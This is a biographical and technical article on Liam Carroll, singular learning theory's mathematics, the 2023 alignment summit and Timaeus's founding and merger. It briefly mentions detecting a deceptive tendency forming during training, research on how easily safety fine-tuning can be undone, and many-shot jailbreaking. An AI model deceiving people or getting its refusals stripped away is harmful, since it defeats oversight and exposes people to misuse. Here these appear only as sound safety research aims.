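# Liam Carroll's part in the 2023 singular learning theory summit and in Timaeus

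## Liam Carroll and the theory he set out to explain

Liam Carroll is a mathematician and AI safety researcher who lives in Australia. His best-known work explains singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics that the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over about twenty years. In June 2023, the two-week Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit introduced SLT to people working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Carroll gave a talk there and wrote a series of introductory posts to go with it. Timaeus, a nonprofit research group that applies SLT to alignment, grew out of the summit. Carroll did not run the summit or found Timaeus, but he was one of the group's collaborators, and it later funded part of his research position.

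Carroll finished a master's degree in mathematics at the University of Melbourne in 2021, supervised by Daniel Murfet, an algebraic geometer (someone who studies the shapes that polynomial equations define). His thesis, as he describes it in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, used Watanabe's theory to ask why neural networks work well on data they have not seen, and tested it on very small networks. He has also been a hiking guide in Tasmania and a teacher of music and mathematics, according to Gradient Institute's staff biography, *Liam Carroll*.

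### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Let w stand for one complete setting of the parameters and d for how many there are. In a neural network w is the list of all the weights, and each w gives a rule p(y|x, w) for how likely an output y is, given an input x. The data come from some true rule q(y|x), which nobody gets to see. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model at w is from the truth:

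K(w) = the average of log [ q(y|x) / p(y|x, w) ], over data drawn from the truth.

K(w) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model reproduces the truth. If the network's outputs carry Gaussian noise with variance 1, K(w) is half the average squared gap between the network's output and the true function. Plotting K(w) as a height above each point w in parameter space gives a landscape. The ordinary loss L(w) is K(w) plus a constant for the noise in the data, so its landscape has the same shape.

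SLT is a theory of Bayesian learning, which never settles on a single w. It starts from a prior φ(w), a spread of probability over all settings, and updates that spread as data arrive. After n data points the result, the posterior, is proportional to

φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)),

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on those n points. Since n sits in the exponent, small differences in loss soon count for a lot. After 1,000 data points, a setting whose loss is lower by 0.01 has gained a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, over its rival.

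In a regular model, any change to the parameters changes the distribution, and K curves upward in every direction around the best setting, like a bowl. (Formally, the Fisher information matrix, which at a perfect setting equals the matrix of second derivatives of K, has an inverse.) Linear regression is the standard example. Much of textbook statistics relies on this bowl shape, which makes the posterior settle into a bell curve around the best w as data accumulate, with a width that shrinks like 1/√n.

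Neural networks break both conditions. An example is the network with one hidden unit, f(x) = q · ReLU(wx), where w and q are now single weights and ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. This network computes 6 · ReLU(x) when w = 1 and q = 6, when w = 2 and q = 3, and for every other pair of positive weights whose product is 6. If the true function is also 6 · ReLU(x), then K is proportional to (wq − 6)² among positive weights, so it is zero along a curve. A bell curve around a single point can't describe that posterior, however much data there is.

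Now suppose the truth is the constant function zero. The same network fits the truth perfectly whenever wq = 0, meaning at least one weight is zero. These perfect settings form two straight lines that cross at the origin. Geometers call the crossing a singularity because the set doesn't look like a smooth line there. A singular model's best settings can form sets like these, with flat directions and crossings.

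The rescaling trick in the first example works for every ReLU unit in every network. On episode 31 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Murfet called such symmetries boring. He was more interested in degeneracy that varies from one setting of the weights to another. A network with ten hidden units can compute the same function as one with six if four are unused, and its weights can then change in many more ways without affecting the output than when all ten are in use. Some solutions to a problem can therefore lie in much flatter regions than others.

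### The learning coefficient

Comparing those regions requires a measure of flatness, and the obvious one, counting flat directions, can be badly wrong where valleys cross. Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* introduces the idea with a network of ten parameters, which has nine effective parameters if it has one flat valley and eight where two valleys cross. The example above has two parameters and two flat directions at the crossing, so the count gives zero effective parameters, even though the function changes when both weights move at once.

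Watanabe's measure uses volume instead. Pick a small tolerance ε and ask what share of all parameter settings, weighted by the prior, has K(w) below ε. Call this share V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does V(ε), and for small ε it behaves roughly like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). A low λ means the volume of nearly perfect settings shrinks slowly, so there is a lot of room near the optimum.

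λ is easy to calculate for a model with one parameter, w. If K = w², then K is below ε when w is within ε^(1/2) of zero, so λ = 1/2. If K = w⁴, then w must be within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4. Cutting ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first volume 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. Both models have one parameter, but the second is half as complex by this measure because its K is flatter near its minimum.

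For a regular model with d parameters, K looks like a sum of d squares near the optimum. The nearly perfect settings fill a d-dimensional ball (or a stretched one) with a radius proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Murfet gave Filan the example of a loss with ten parameters that is locally a sum of only eight squares, so λ is 4 instead of the regular value of 5. Where the two lines cross, λ is 1/2, ignoring a slowly changing logarithmic factor. That amounts to one effective parameter, which is a more sensible answer than zero. In singular models λ is never more than d/2.

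λ is hard to find for a realistic model. Watanabe's method relies on Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a deep theorem of algebraic geometry. The theorem guarantees a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers near any singular point. One can then calculate λ from the exponents, after correcting for how the new coordinates stretch volume. Murfet said that for years it took roughly one PhD student to work out one model.

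Researchers now estimate the number by sampling settings near a trained network. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced an estimator of this kind and applied it to image models, language models and deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. Deep linear networks are chains of matrix multiplications with no nonlinear step. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already derived their true values, and the estimates matched them well. Language models have no known true value to check against, and Murfet told AXRP that he trusts changes in the estimate during training more than the figure itself.

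### Free energy

The learning coefficient matters because it enters the formula for where the posterior puts its probability. Take a region of parameter space, add up φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w)) over it, and take minus the logarithm. The result is the region's free energy F, a name borrowed from physics. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. Watanabe proved that for large n, up to smaller terms,

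F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of data points, L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient at the most singular of the points with that loss. The first term is a penalty for fitting the data badly, and it grows in proportion to n. The second is a penalty for complexity, and it grows much more slowly.

The log n term can be derived roughly as follows. After n data points, only parameter settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the region's best still carry much weight. By the definition of λ, their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. In a regular model λ = d/2 everywhere, so the complexity penalty is the same in every region and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, which statisticians have long used to choose between models. In a singular model the penalty differs from region to region, so something like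 model selection happens inside a single network.

Suppose a simple region has L = 0.51 and λ = 2, while a more complex one fits slightly better, with L = 0.50 and λ = 5. At n = 1,000, their free energies are about 523.8 and 534.5, and nearly all the probability is on the simple region. At n = 10,000, they are about 5,118 and 5,046, and nearly all the probability is on the complex region. The free energies are equal at around 2,300 data points. SLT researchers call each region a phase and this kind of shift a Bayesian phase transition. A regular model has nothing comparable, since its posterior concentrates around a single point.

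The formula also implies that one more data point raises the free energy by about L + λ/n, which is, on average, the Bayesian prediction error on a new example. If two regions fit equally well, the one with the lower λ should therefore predict new data better. This is SLT's explanation of how a network with far more weights than it seems to need can avoid merely memorising its data.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to real networks. Engineers train them with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts a single w to reduce the loss and never computes a posterior. Carroll calls the link between SGD and the posterior a "key open problem" in *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor* (2023), one of the introductory posts. Deep linear networks provide partial evidence for a link. When they start from small weights, they tend to find a crude solution first and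 then add complexity a step at a time, which is the order the free energy formula would suggest. Murfet considers it a big leap from these networks to networks in general.

A low λ means that many nearby settings do almost the same thing, but it is not obvious that the function they compute is "simple" in any everyday sense. Filan pressed Murfet on this. Murfet thinks it is a mistake to treat the learning coefficient as the length of a description. It also reflects robustness, so a longer set of instructions that tolerates small mistakes may have a lower λ than a shorter set whose result the smallest mistake would ruin.

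### How the theory reached alignment researchers

None of this was originally about AI safety, but the idea of phases attracted alignment researchers. If a network acquires its internal structure in distinct steps, and a measurable quantity such as λ changes at each step, someone monitoring the training run could tell when something new was forming and examine it immediately. They might detect a tendency to deceive, for example, while it was still forming, and the developers could intervene or stop the run. Lin (2023), in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, described the more modest hope of understanding what happens during learning well enough to steer the result, and added that this would not solve alignment on its own.

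Murfet had a further reason, which was a worry based on an argument by the alignment researcher Nate Soares. Much alignment work adjusts the training data, for example by adding human ratings of a model's answers. Murfet worried that general skills such as planning reflect deep patterns in the data, while the good behaviour that developers add reflects a shallower one that would break down first when conditions changed. A theory of how patterns in data become structure in a network might show which parts of that structure would survive such a change. He acknowledged that this was a motivating story without much support yet.

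He had come to SLT from pure mathematics. After the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and early evidence that networks improve predictably with scale, he looked for mathematics that might explain deep learning and opened Watanabe's book on algebraic geometry and statistics. He first thought it couldn't possibly be true and put the book away, but he later came back to it. The field was tiny, mostly Watanabe with his students and a few collaborators in Japan. In Melbourne, Murfet worked on it with his colleague Susan Wei and a handful of students. From 2021, metauni, an online seminar community that met inside the game platform Roblox, hosted lectures on the subject.

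The link to alignment began when Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was interested in alignment, emailed Murfet to ask what SLT could contribute to it. Murfet missed the first message, and when Gietelink Oldenziel persisted, he said no. He changed his mind as he read more about the problem, partly through conversations with a former master's student, Matt Farrugia-Roberts. He then sketched a plan to study how structure develops in a network much as a biologist studies an embryo, and Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland and others took it further. Hoogland later said on AXRP's *38.2* (2024) that Murfet "really put forth this agenda of applying SLT to alignment".

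Most alignment readers first learned of the theory through Hoogland, who came to it from physics. Filan remembers politely encouraging Hoogland when he mentioned an interest in "this weird math theory" at a conference. On 18 January 2023 Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* appeared on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers read. He had written it in a training programme for new alignment researchers, with comments from Murfet and Gietelink Oldenziel. The post was enthusiastic but listed objections, and Hoogland's biggest doubt was about what Bayesian inference has to do with SGD. He wrote that he was "deeply indebted" for his understanding of the theory to two sources besides Watanabe, the metauni seminars and Carroll's master's thesis. The thesis had therefore begun to shape what alignment researchers read about SLT five months before Carroll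 spoke at the summit.

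## What Carroll contributed to the June 2023 summit

The summit began on 19 June 2023 with an online week called the Primer, whose lectures were live-streamed from the Topos Institute, a research institute in Berkeley. The organisers aimed it at anyone with the equivalent of a technical undergraduate degree, according to their announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity* (2023). The subjects included thermodynamics, catastrophe theory (the mathematics of how gradual changes cause sudden jumps), algebraic geometry and SLT. Other sessions covered experiments, AI alignment and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs.

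The second week started on 24 June at the Rose Garden Inn in Berkeley, with research talks, open discussion and a hackathon for building tools based on SLT. Its main subject was the toy model of superposition, a tiny network that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had used to study how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. The model is small enough to analyse exactly. On 26 June, for example, Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, took the case of two features in one dimension and tried to find exactly how rare the features must be for the network to store both.

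The organisers said that about 140 people took part online and 40 in person, and that they had recorded over 30 hours of lectures. These figures come from their funding application on Manifund, a website where people seek grants for charitable projects. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 0. Distilling Singular Learning Theory*, put the recordings at over 20 hours.

Carroll lectured at the summit and wrote its companion reading, but he did not organise it. The application's core team of four, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden, wrote that "we ran" the summit. The announcement listed five speakers (Murfet, Wei, Lin, Gietelink Oldenziel and Hoogland) and "others", without naming Carroll. He describes his talk on his website under June 2023, but gives no title or day. He later reminded another participant of a conversation they had had in Berkeley, so he was there in person.

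### The introductory posts

The reading was a five-part sequence on LessWrong called "Distilling Singular Learning Theory". The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on risks from AI among other things, paid for it. *April 2023*, the fund's grant report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists $8,000 to Carroll in February 2023 as a six-week stipend for blog posts explaining SLT to a computer science audience. The grant was well below the report's average of about $37,000.

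Carroll timed the posts to the summit. The first two main parts came out on 16 and 18 June, just before the Primer. The third followed on 20 June and the last on 24 June, when the Berkeley week began. Readers needed some Bayesian statistics and multivariable calculus, but not the algebraic geometry that had kept most people away from Watanabe's books.

Part 0 is an overview and reading list. In it, Carroll distinguishes Watanabe's proven theorems from their implications for modern deep learning and alignment, which he calls speculative. Part 1 covers singular models and the learning coefficient λ. In Part 2, Carroll uses the free energy formula to argue that singular models obey a form of Occam's razor.

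Part 3 classifies all the ways to change the weights of a network with one layer of hidden ReLU units without changing the function it computes. Rescaling a unit's weights and swapping two units always work. Two other ways exist only for particular true functions, when a unit is redundant or when the direction of every unit can be reversed at once. Part 4 uses these two special cases to produce phase transitions.

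Carroll had planned another part about alignment, but *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) covered that subject after the summit, and he linked to that post instead.

A follow-up conference took place in Oxford that November. In *Apply for the 2023 Developmental Interpretability Conference!* (2023), its organisers "highly recommend" Carroll's sequence as preparation and add, more tentatively, that participants "may also benefit" from the summit's lectures.

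### The argument of the talk

Carroll's talk was about why phase transitions should happen at all. It started with toy landscapes and went on to the experiments from his thesis.

The argument begins with the free energy formula, F ≈ nL + λ log n. A phase's share of the posterior is proportional to exp(−F), so to compare two phases one only needs the difference between their free energies:

F_A − F_B ≈ n(L_A − L_B) + (λ_A − λ_B) log n.

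If phase A fits the data worse but is simpler, the first term counts against it and the second counts in its favour. The first term grows faster with n, so A can dominate only when n is small. If one phase is both more accurate and simpler, it dominates at every n and there is no transition.

Here is an invented example. Phase A has a loss 0.02 higher than phase B, and their learning coefficients are 1 and 3. They tie when

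0.02n = 2 log n,

using the natural logarithm, which happens at n ≈ 647. With 200 data points, A's free energy is lower by about 6.6, so the odds are more than 700 to 1 in its favour. With 2,000 data points, B's is lower by about 24.8, and the odds are tens of billions to one the other way. The change is quick but not instantaneous. A is still ahead by roughly 10 to 1 at 510 data points, and B leads by about the same margin at 780. (All these odds ignore the smaller terms that the formula leaves out.)

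Carroll calls this a first-order transition, a term from physics. The usual example is boiling. Water can be liquid or vapour, and at 100°C vapour replaces liquid as the state with the lower free energy. In a second-order transition, as he uses the term, a phase appears, disappears or merges with another.

One of his toy landscapes shows a merger. It has a single parameter w and a dial θ that runs from 0 to 1:

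K(w) = (w + 1 − θ)² (w − 1 + θ)⁴.

For θ below 1, there are two minima. K behaves like a square near one and like a fourth power near the other, so their learning coefficients λ are 1/2 and 1/4. As θ rises, the minima move towards each other. At θ = 1 they merge into one, K becomes w⁶, and λ is 1/6, so the merged minimum is simpler than either of the original two.

This example varies something other than the amount of data. A transition can come from changing anything that affects the posterior, including the prior, the model or the true distribution. Carroll's thesis experiments varied the true distribution.

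### The thesis experiments

In the first experiment, both the network and the true function had two hidden ReLU units. The inputs x were points in a square, drawn uniformly, and the true function was

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x − 1/3) + ReLU(w₂·x − 1/3),

with w₁ = (cos θ, sin θ) and w₂ = (−cos θ, sin θ). At θ = 0 the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. As θ increases they rotate towards each other, and at θ = π/2 (about 1.57) they coincide. One unit can then do the work of both.

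At that point the network has two ways to be exactly right, which are the two phases. Either both units stay active and share the computation, or one does all of it while the other has an effective weight of zero. A one-unit solution needs five parameters: two input weights, a bias, an output weight and an overall output bias. A two-unit solution needs nine. SLT therefore suggests that the posterior should be more concentrated in the one-unit phase.

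Carroll tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that treats a setting of the weights as a particle that rolls over the landscape and gets random pushes. In the long run, the particle visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. He used the No-U-Turn Sampler, a version that stops each roll when the path starts to double back. For every value of θ, he ran four trials of 20,000 samples each and looked at where the samples fell.

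As expected, the one-unit phase was dominant at θ = π/2, and the two-unit phase had almost no probability left. More surprisingly, the one-unit phase was already dominant at θ ≈ 1.26, when the true weight vectors were still about 36 degrees apart and no one-unit network could match the function exactly. Its remaining error had become small enough for its simplicity to outweigh. This was a first-order transition, because one existing phase replaced another as the more probable one.

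Watanabe's main theorems require K to be analytic, which roughly means infinitely smooth. ReLU has a corner at zero, so strictly speaking λ is not defined for these networks. However, Watanabe has proved an upper bound on their free energy that uses half the parameter count of the smallest equivalent network in place of λ. That half-count is 2.5 for one unit and 4.5 for two, a gap of 2, as in the invented example.

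A more practical concern is that Carroll's prior, a bell curve centred on zero, might itself favour switching a unit off. He saw the same behaviour with flatter priors, but the sampler often became unstable with them, so the check was incomplete.

The second experiment used three hidden units whose true weight vectors pointed in directions 120 degrees apart. When the vectors have equal length, they sum to zero, so all three can be reversed without changing the function the network computes. This follows from the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Summed over the three units, the z terms leave only a constant, which the output bias can absorb. In the middle of the square, the original units are all inactive, whereas the reversed units are all active and cancel one another out.

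Carroll then stretched one of the true vectors from length 1 to length 3, so that the reversed solution was no longer exact. The original orientation had the higher posterior probability throughout, even at length 1, where both solutions were exact. The reversed phase kept some probability at first and vanished at a length of about 2. This was a second-order transition, because a phase disappeared without changing which phase was most probable. It did not surprise Carroll, who had designed the stretching to spoil the reversed solution. It is less clear why the reversed phase was less probable even at length 1. He speculated that the two phases have the same λ and differ only in finer details of their geometry.

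Neither experiment measured free energy or λ, which were very hard to estimate by sampling at the time. Carroll inferred the transitions from pictures of the posterior. The first experiment is good evidence that a simpler, slightly wrong solution can beat an exact one in a real, though very small, network, but it does not test the formula's numerical predictions.

### Objections and replies

Several readers pressed Carroll on the unproven link between the posterior and SGD. One commented on the second post that he had not shown that low-λ solutions were the useful ones networks find. Carroll replied that the posterior concentrates on low-λ solutions if they fit well enough, but that it was not yet known whether SGD does the same.

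Another reader, Leon Lang, read all the posts and noticed a problem with one of the toy landscapes. As data accumulate, the posterior moves from one valley to a better one, but SGD would presumably stay in the valley where it started. Carroll agreed that SGD "just gets stuck in the basin it was closest to". In the toy example, a network that had settled in phase A might therefore still be there long after the 647th data point. Carroll thought that very high-dimensional landscapes might behave differently, but nobody knew how.

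A different complaint was that the mathematics was heavier than necessary. A commenter under Part 0 pointed out that a network on a real computer is a string of N bits, so it has a finite number of settings, 2^N. Define the complexity of a function f as

c(f) = N log 2 − log(number of settings that compute f).

Functions that many settings compute then have low complexity. If SGD visits settings with probability proportional to exp(−βL), where β is a constant, the probability of ending up with f is proportional to exp(−c(f) − βL(f)). This gives a tradeoff between fit and complexity without any algebraic geometry, and the commenter asked what SLT added.

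SLT does add something to the counting argument, in which c(f) is a fixed number for each function, because the penalty in Watanabe's formula grows with log n at a rate set by λ. A defender of SLT made a similar point in the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, saying that the overall volume of a region affects only a constant in its free energy, while λ measures how much information it takes to make a nearly correct setting more precise. Still, the idea that common functions have an advantage does not depend on SLT.

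Someone else objected to how the posts contrasted SLT with "classical" theory. Carroll's summary said that classical results measure complexity by the number of parameters, which the commenter called "a bit of a strawman". Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) theory, a central part of classical learning theory, instead measures how many different behaviours a class of models can produce. The commenter conceded that VC theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise either. The objection to the label "classical" seems right, because Carroll was comparing SLT with the Bayesian information criterion and the statistics of regular models, where the number of parameters does measure complexity.

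### Skalse's criticism

The most thorough objection came from Joar Skalse, who attended the summit and published his criticism almost six months later. He argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalise, because nothing in it guarantees that a low λ goes with a simple function. His example was a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

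Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). The natural guess is the constant function f(x) = 1, but f(x) = x⁴ fits equally well. Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because it uses only θ₁ and leaves the other parameters free to move in many directions. The model would then tend to learn the more complicated function.

The details of Skalse's example need a small correction. With each function in turn as the truth, λ is 5/2 for both, and x⁴ is favoured only by a slowly changing logarithmic factor. But it is easy to build a model that does what Skalse wanted, such as f(x) = a·x⁴ + b⁵. For the function x⁴, a contributes 1/2 to λ and b only 1/10, since K grows like b¹⁰ around b = 0, for a total of 0.6. For the constant function 1, each contributes 1/2, for a total of 1. So λ can favour the less natural function, depending on how the parameters enter the model.

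Skalse concluded that the explanation must lie in how a network's architecture maps parameters to functions, which seems to strongly favour simple functions. He argued that SLT is no longer needed to explain generalisation once one assumes this. He also thought proofs about unlimited data were uninteresting, because classical theory already guarantees good generalisation in that case. He was not worried about the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning, because he believed the two behave similarly in practice.

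Murfet answered by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far too many parameters can generalise at all, which he thought SLT came close to settling, apart from doubts about the infinite-data limit and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data, and he agreed that the theory's results were "far from" an answer. SLT does narrow the second question, largely to why networks have low learning coefficients on such data. Skalse replied that Murfet had stated the criticism better than Skalse himself had. Murfet also admitted that he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who believed SLT had answered the second question, and he called Skalse's complaint about the messaging fair.

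Some of that complaint was aimed at Carroll, whose second post is titled "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Carroll defended the title, saying that hardly anyone knew about SLT when he wrote the post, so it made sense to get readers' attention first and be careful later in the post. He had told a commenter that the posts did not try to prove why some architectures work better than others. He liked the polynomial example, which he and Skalse had discussed in Berkeley, but considered it pathological. In his own experiment, after all, the posterior had favored the one-unit network, which is simpler by any standard.

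Skalse agreed that the example was artificial and that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but he argued that this is an extra assumption about networks, which SLT does not prove. He was right, and the title of Carroll's post suggests more than the theory proves. The criticism weakens the talk much less, because the talk was about phase transitions. Skalse thought SLT was a good candidate for explaining sudden changes in what a network does, and Murfet said he valued it more for this than for explaining generalisation.

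## Who founded Timaeus, and where Carroll stood

Timaeus grew out of a plan for six months of research. On 12 July 2023, within two weeks of the summit's end, Hoogland and the three others who had run it published their agenda for developmental interpretability, the attempt to understand a neural network through the stages in which its structure forms. Carroll was not one of the four.

The four then applied through Manifund for funding for the first phase of the plan. They wanted to find out whether phase transitions shape how networks learn, and they promised to produce papers. They also proposed a fellowship to assess whether the research might speed up dangerous AI capabilities. They had no other funding at that point, though they had sent similar requests to the grant programmes Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

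Timaeus received its first funding, about $143,000, in August 2023, according to Manifund (2026). The money came from regrantors, people who each get a budget from Manifund to donate as they choose. The main ones were Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger, an alignment researcher who became an adviser to Timaeus, already knew the team, having supervised Hoogland in a training programme. Hoogland later said that the grant let them start months earlier than they otherwise could have.

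### The launch

Timaeus announced itself on 22 October 2023. It took its name from the dialogue in which Plato matches the elements of the world to regular solids. The group acknowledged in its announcement that the theory is wrong, but the founders liked the idea that mathematics can explain nature. Timaeus had no office at first, and an outside organisation, Ashgro, received and managed its money as its fiscal sponsor.

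Timaeus published two versions of the announcement, which differ on Murfet's position. On LessWrong, it listed a core team of Hoogland as executive director, van Wingerden on operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel on strategy and outreach. Murfet appeared just below them as the person who had established the research agenda. On the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for people interested in doing the most good, Timaeus listed Murfet with the other three in the core team, as research director.

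The three-person list may be a later edit. The EA Forum version describes Jake Mendel, a collaborator, as an independent researcher, while the LessWrong version places him at Apollo Research, a job he took later. In a progress report four months after the launch, Timaeus (2024) also counted three core members and described Murfet's group at the University of Melbourne as a collaborator. But Timaeus (2025) recalled starting with "a team of four".

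Murfet had a university job throughout this time. He left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, as he explains in *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*, his profile for MATS, which trains alignment researchers. His formal title therefore seems to have been unsettled for the first year or so, even though the whole project was based on his research agenda.

### Was Carroll a founder?

Both versions of the announcement list Carroll under "Friends and Collaborators" as an independent AI safety researcher. The EA Forum list has 13 names, including the statistician Susan Wei and five PhD students with ties to Melbourne. A note below the names says that inclusion did not imply endorsement of Timaeus's views. The list therefore shows that Carroll was working with the group, but not that he belonged to it or agreed with its plans.

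Such a list might understate what someone did. But if Carroll had helped to found Timaeus, there should be some trace of it in at least one of several other places.

The first is the byline of the announcement. The post appears on the LessWrong profile pages of Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, but not on Carroll's. A March 2024 post appears on both Carroll's page and Hoogland's, so the site lists joint posts under each author, and Carroll evidently did not co-write the announcement. By itself, this is weak evidence that he was not a founder, since a founder can leave the writing to others.

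The funding application is better evidence. The applicants were trying to convince donors that they had a strong team, and Carroll's thesis and posts would have helped their case, but they named only themselves and wrote, "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us." They also mentioned a shortlist of outside researchers they hoped to hire, without giving names. Carroll may have been on it, but that would make him a possible recruit, not a founder.

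Carroll's own biographies also suggest that he was not a founder of Timaeus. On LessWrong he introduces himself as a "mathematician, musician, hiking guide" and a researcher with joint funding from Timaeus and the Gradient Institute. His staff profile at the Gradient Institute says he was an independent researcher before he joined. Neither mentions founding Timaeus, and he probably would have included that if he mentioned guiding hikes in Tasmania.

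Sources disagree about who founded Timaeus. Manifund calls Hoogland "the founder", while MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* calls him "the co-founder" without naming the others. *Embryology of AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, names Hoogland and Murfet as the founders. The broadest reasonable list is the core team of four in the EA Forum announcement. None of these accounts includes Carroll.

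The best evidence that Carroll had a larger part is a sentence in the EA Forum version. Timaeus wrote that it had been "engaging with a range of people" since it began planning in June 2023, and listed Carroll among them. The summit was also in June, so he could well have talked with the founders there about the new organisation. But the same sentence names a dozen other people, and nobody has proposed that they were all founders.

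### From independent researcher to a shared post

After the launch, Carroll worked on Timaeus's agenda with his own grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $50,900 under "Carroll Developmental Interpretability" and marks it as a Lightspeed grant. Timaeus had applied to Lightspeed separately.

According to Carroll, Lightspeed supported "Growth and Form in a Toy Model of Superposition", his November 2023 post with Edmund Lau, one of the Melbourne PhD students. The post explained a paper by Lau and other members of the Melbourne circle, not including Carroll. In its progress report the following February, Timaeus called Carroll and Lau "our collaborators". Timaeus had six staff by then. One was Zach Furman, who had been listed with Carroll as a collaborator at the launch and had since become a research assistant, while Carroll was still independent.

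That changed by about the middle of 2024, when Timaeus applied to Manifund again. Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* gave Carroll's affiliation as "then independent, now Timaeus / Gradient". The Gradient Institute is a Sydney nonprofit that advises Australian companies and government on AI. When the institute welcomed Carroll as a researcher, it said that Timaeus was jointly funding his work. His job was to use SLT to build tools for AI safety assurance, meaning ways to check that a system is safe.

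Gradient had spent five years advising on AI policy but lacked Timaeus's mathematics and its software for estimating learning coefficients. Timaeus had little experience of government. The partners hoped that results about the inside of a network would reach people who write rules for AI.

Timaeus and Gradient's first joint project was about safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, which may undo the refusals. The team wanted to measure how deep the safety training goes. The learning coefficient reflects robustness to changes in the weights, so they hoped that a version restricted to certain weights or certain kinds of data, such as harmful requests, might show how easily someone could reverse the safety training in models with about 7 billion parameters.

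They planned to submit the work to a conference in early 2025, but it is not clear what became of it. The closing report on the Manifund grant, which Hoogland posted in August 2026, covers four other projects and does not mention this one. Of those four, the closest to Carroll's research was a study of many-shot jailbreaking, which means getting a model to misbehave by filling its prompt with many examples. The plan was to build on a paper Carroll was leading about how a network switches from one algorithm to another. According to the report, the group did not do this study, though it later worked on related questions. Plans changed partly because Timaeus received $80,680 of the $670,000 it had asked for.

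The shared post also led Carroll to help organise the first Australian AI Safety Forum, a kind of work he had not done at the 2023 summit. The forum was held at the University of Sydney on 7 and 8 November 2024. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* lists him as one of six organisers, along with Murfet, Gradient's chief scientist Tiberio Caetano, and three others. Timaeus and Gradient were among the event's supporters. A senior official from Australia's industry and science department opened the forum, and the sessions covered governance as well as technical research. Much of the discussion was about what Australia could contribute to international work on AI safety. The forum brought alignment researchers and policymakers together, which was close to the purpose of the partnership.

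His research also broadened to include the risks of using several language-model agents together. In August 2025 he co-authored the Gradient Institute paper *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

By this time Timaeus helped pay for Carroll's position and sometimes listed itself as part of his affiliation. His employer was Gradient, though, and his institutional connection to Timaeus began at least several months after the launch. Someone who came across him in 2024 or 2025 might easily have mistaken him for one of the original team.

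### How Timaeus grew, and the merger

Timaeus was growing quickly. SFF gave it $455,000 in late 2023, and by the time of the second Manifund application it had raised about $800,000 since its launch. The group had eight staff by February 2025 and expected around $2.5 million for the year. Manifund later reported that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, gave Timaeus two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million.

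Adam Gleave, who leads the safety research organisation FAR.AI and informally advised Timaeus, backed its second application because the team had worked well and fast. He disclosed his ties to the group. He said that he did not understand SLT well enough to judge it and was somewhat sceptical, having seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. He expected Timaeus to notice if SLT failed too and move on to something better.

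In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was joining forces with researchers from the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body it had already worked with. Clark (2026) reported the news in *Import AI 461* on 15 June, calling the new organisation by its first name, Sequent. It was soon renamed Resolution, and Hoogland confirmed in his August report that Timaeus had merged into it.

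The new nonprofit, Resolution, has a broader aim than Timaeus had. It aims to find stronger reasons to believe that a very capable AI will be safe before anyone trains it, and SLT is one of several approaches it plans to pursue. Resolution lists seven founding team members in its founding post. Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi come from Timaeus, while Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau come from AISI. The directors of the research areas will report to Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist. Neither Carroll nor Gietelink Oldenziel, the remaining member of the 2023 core team, is on the list.

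Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Manifund calls the grant Coefficient Giving's largest for AI safety so far. Final confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation.

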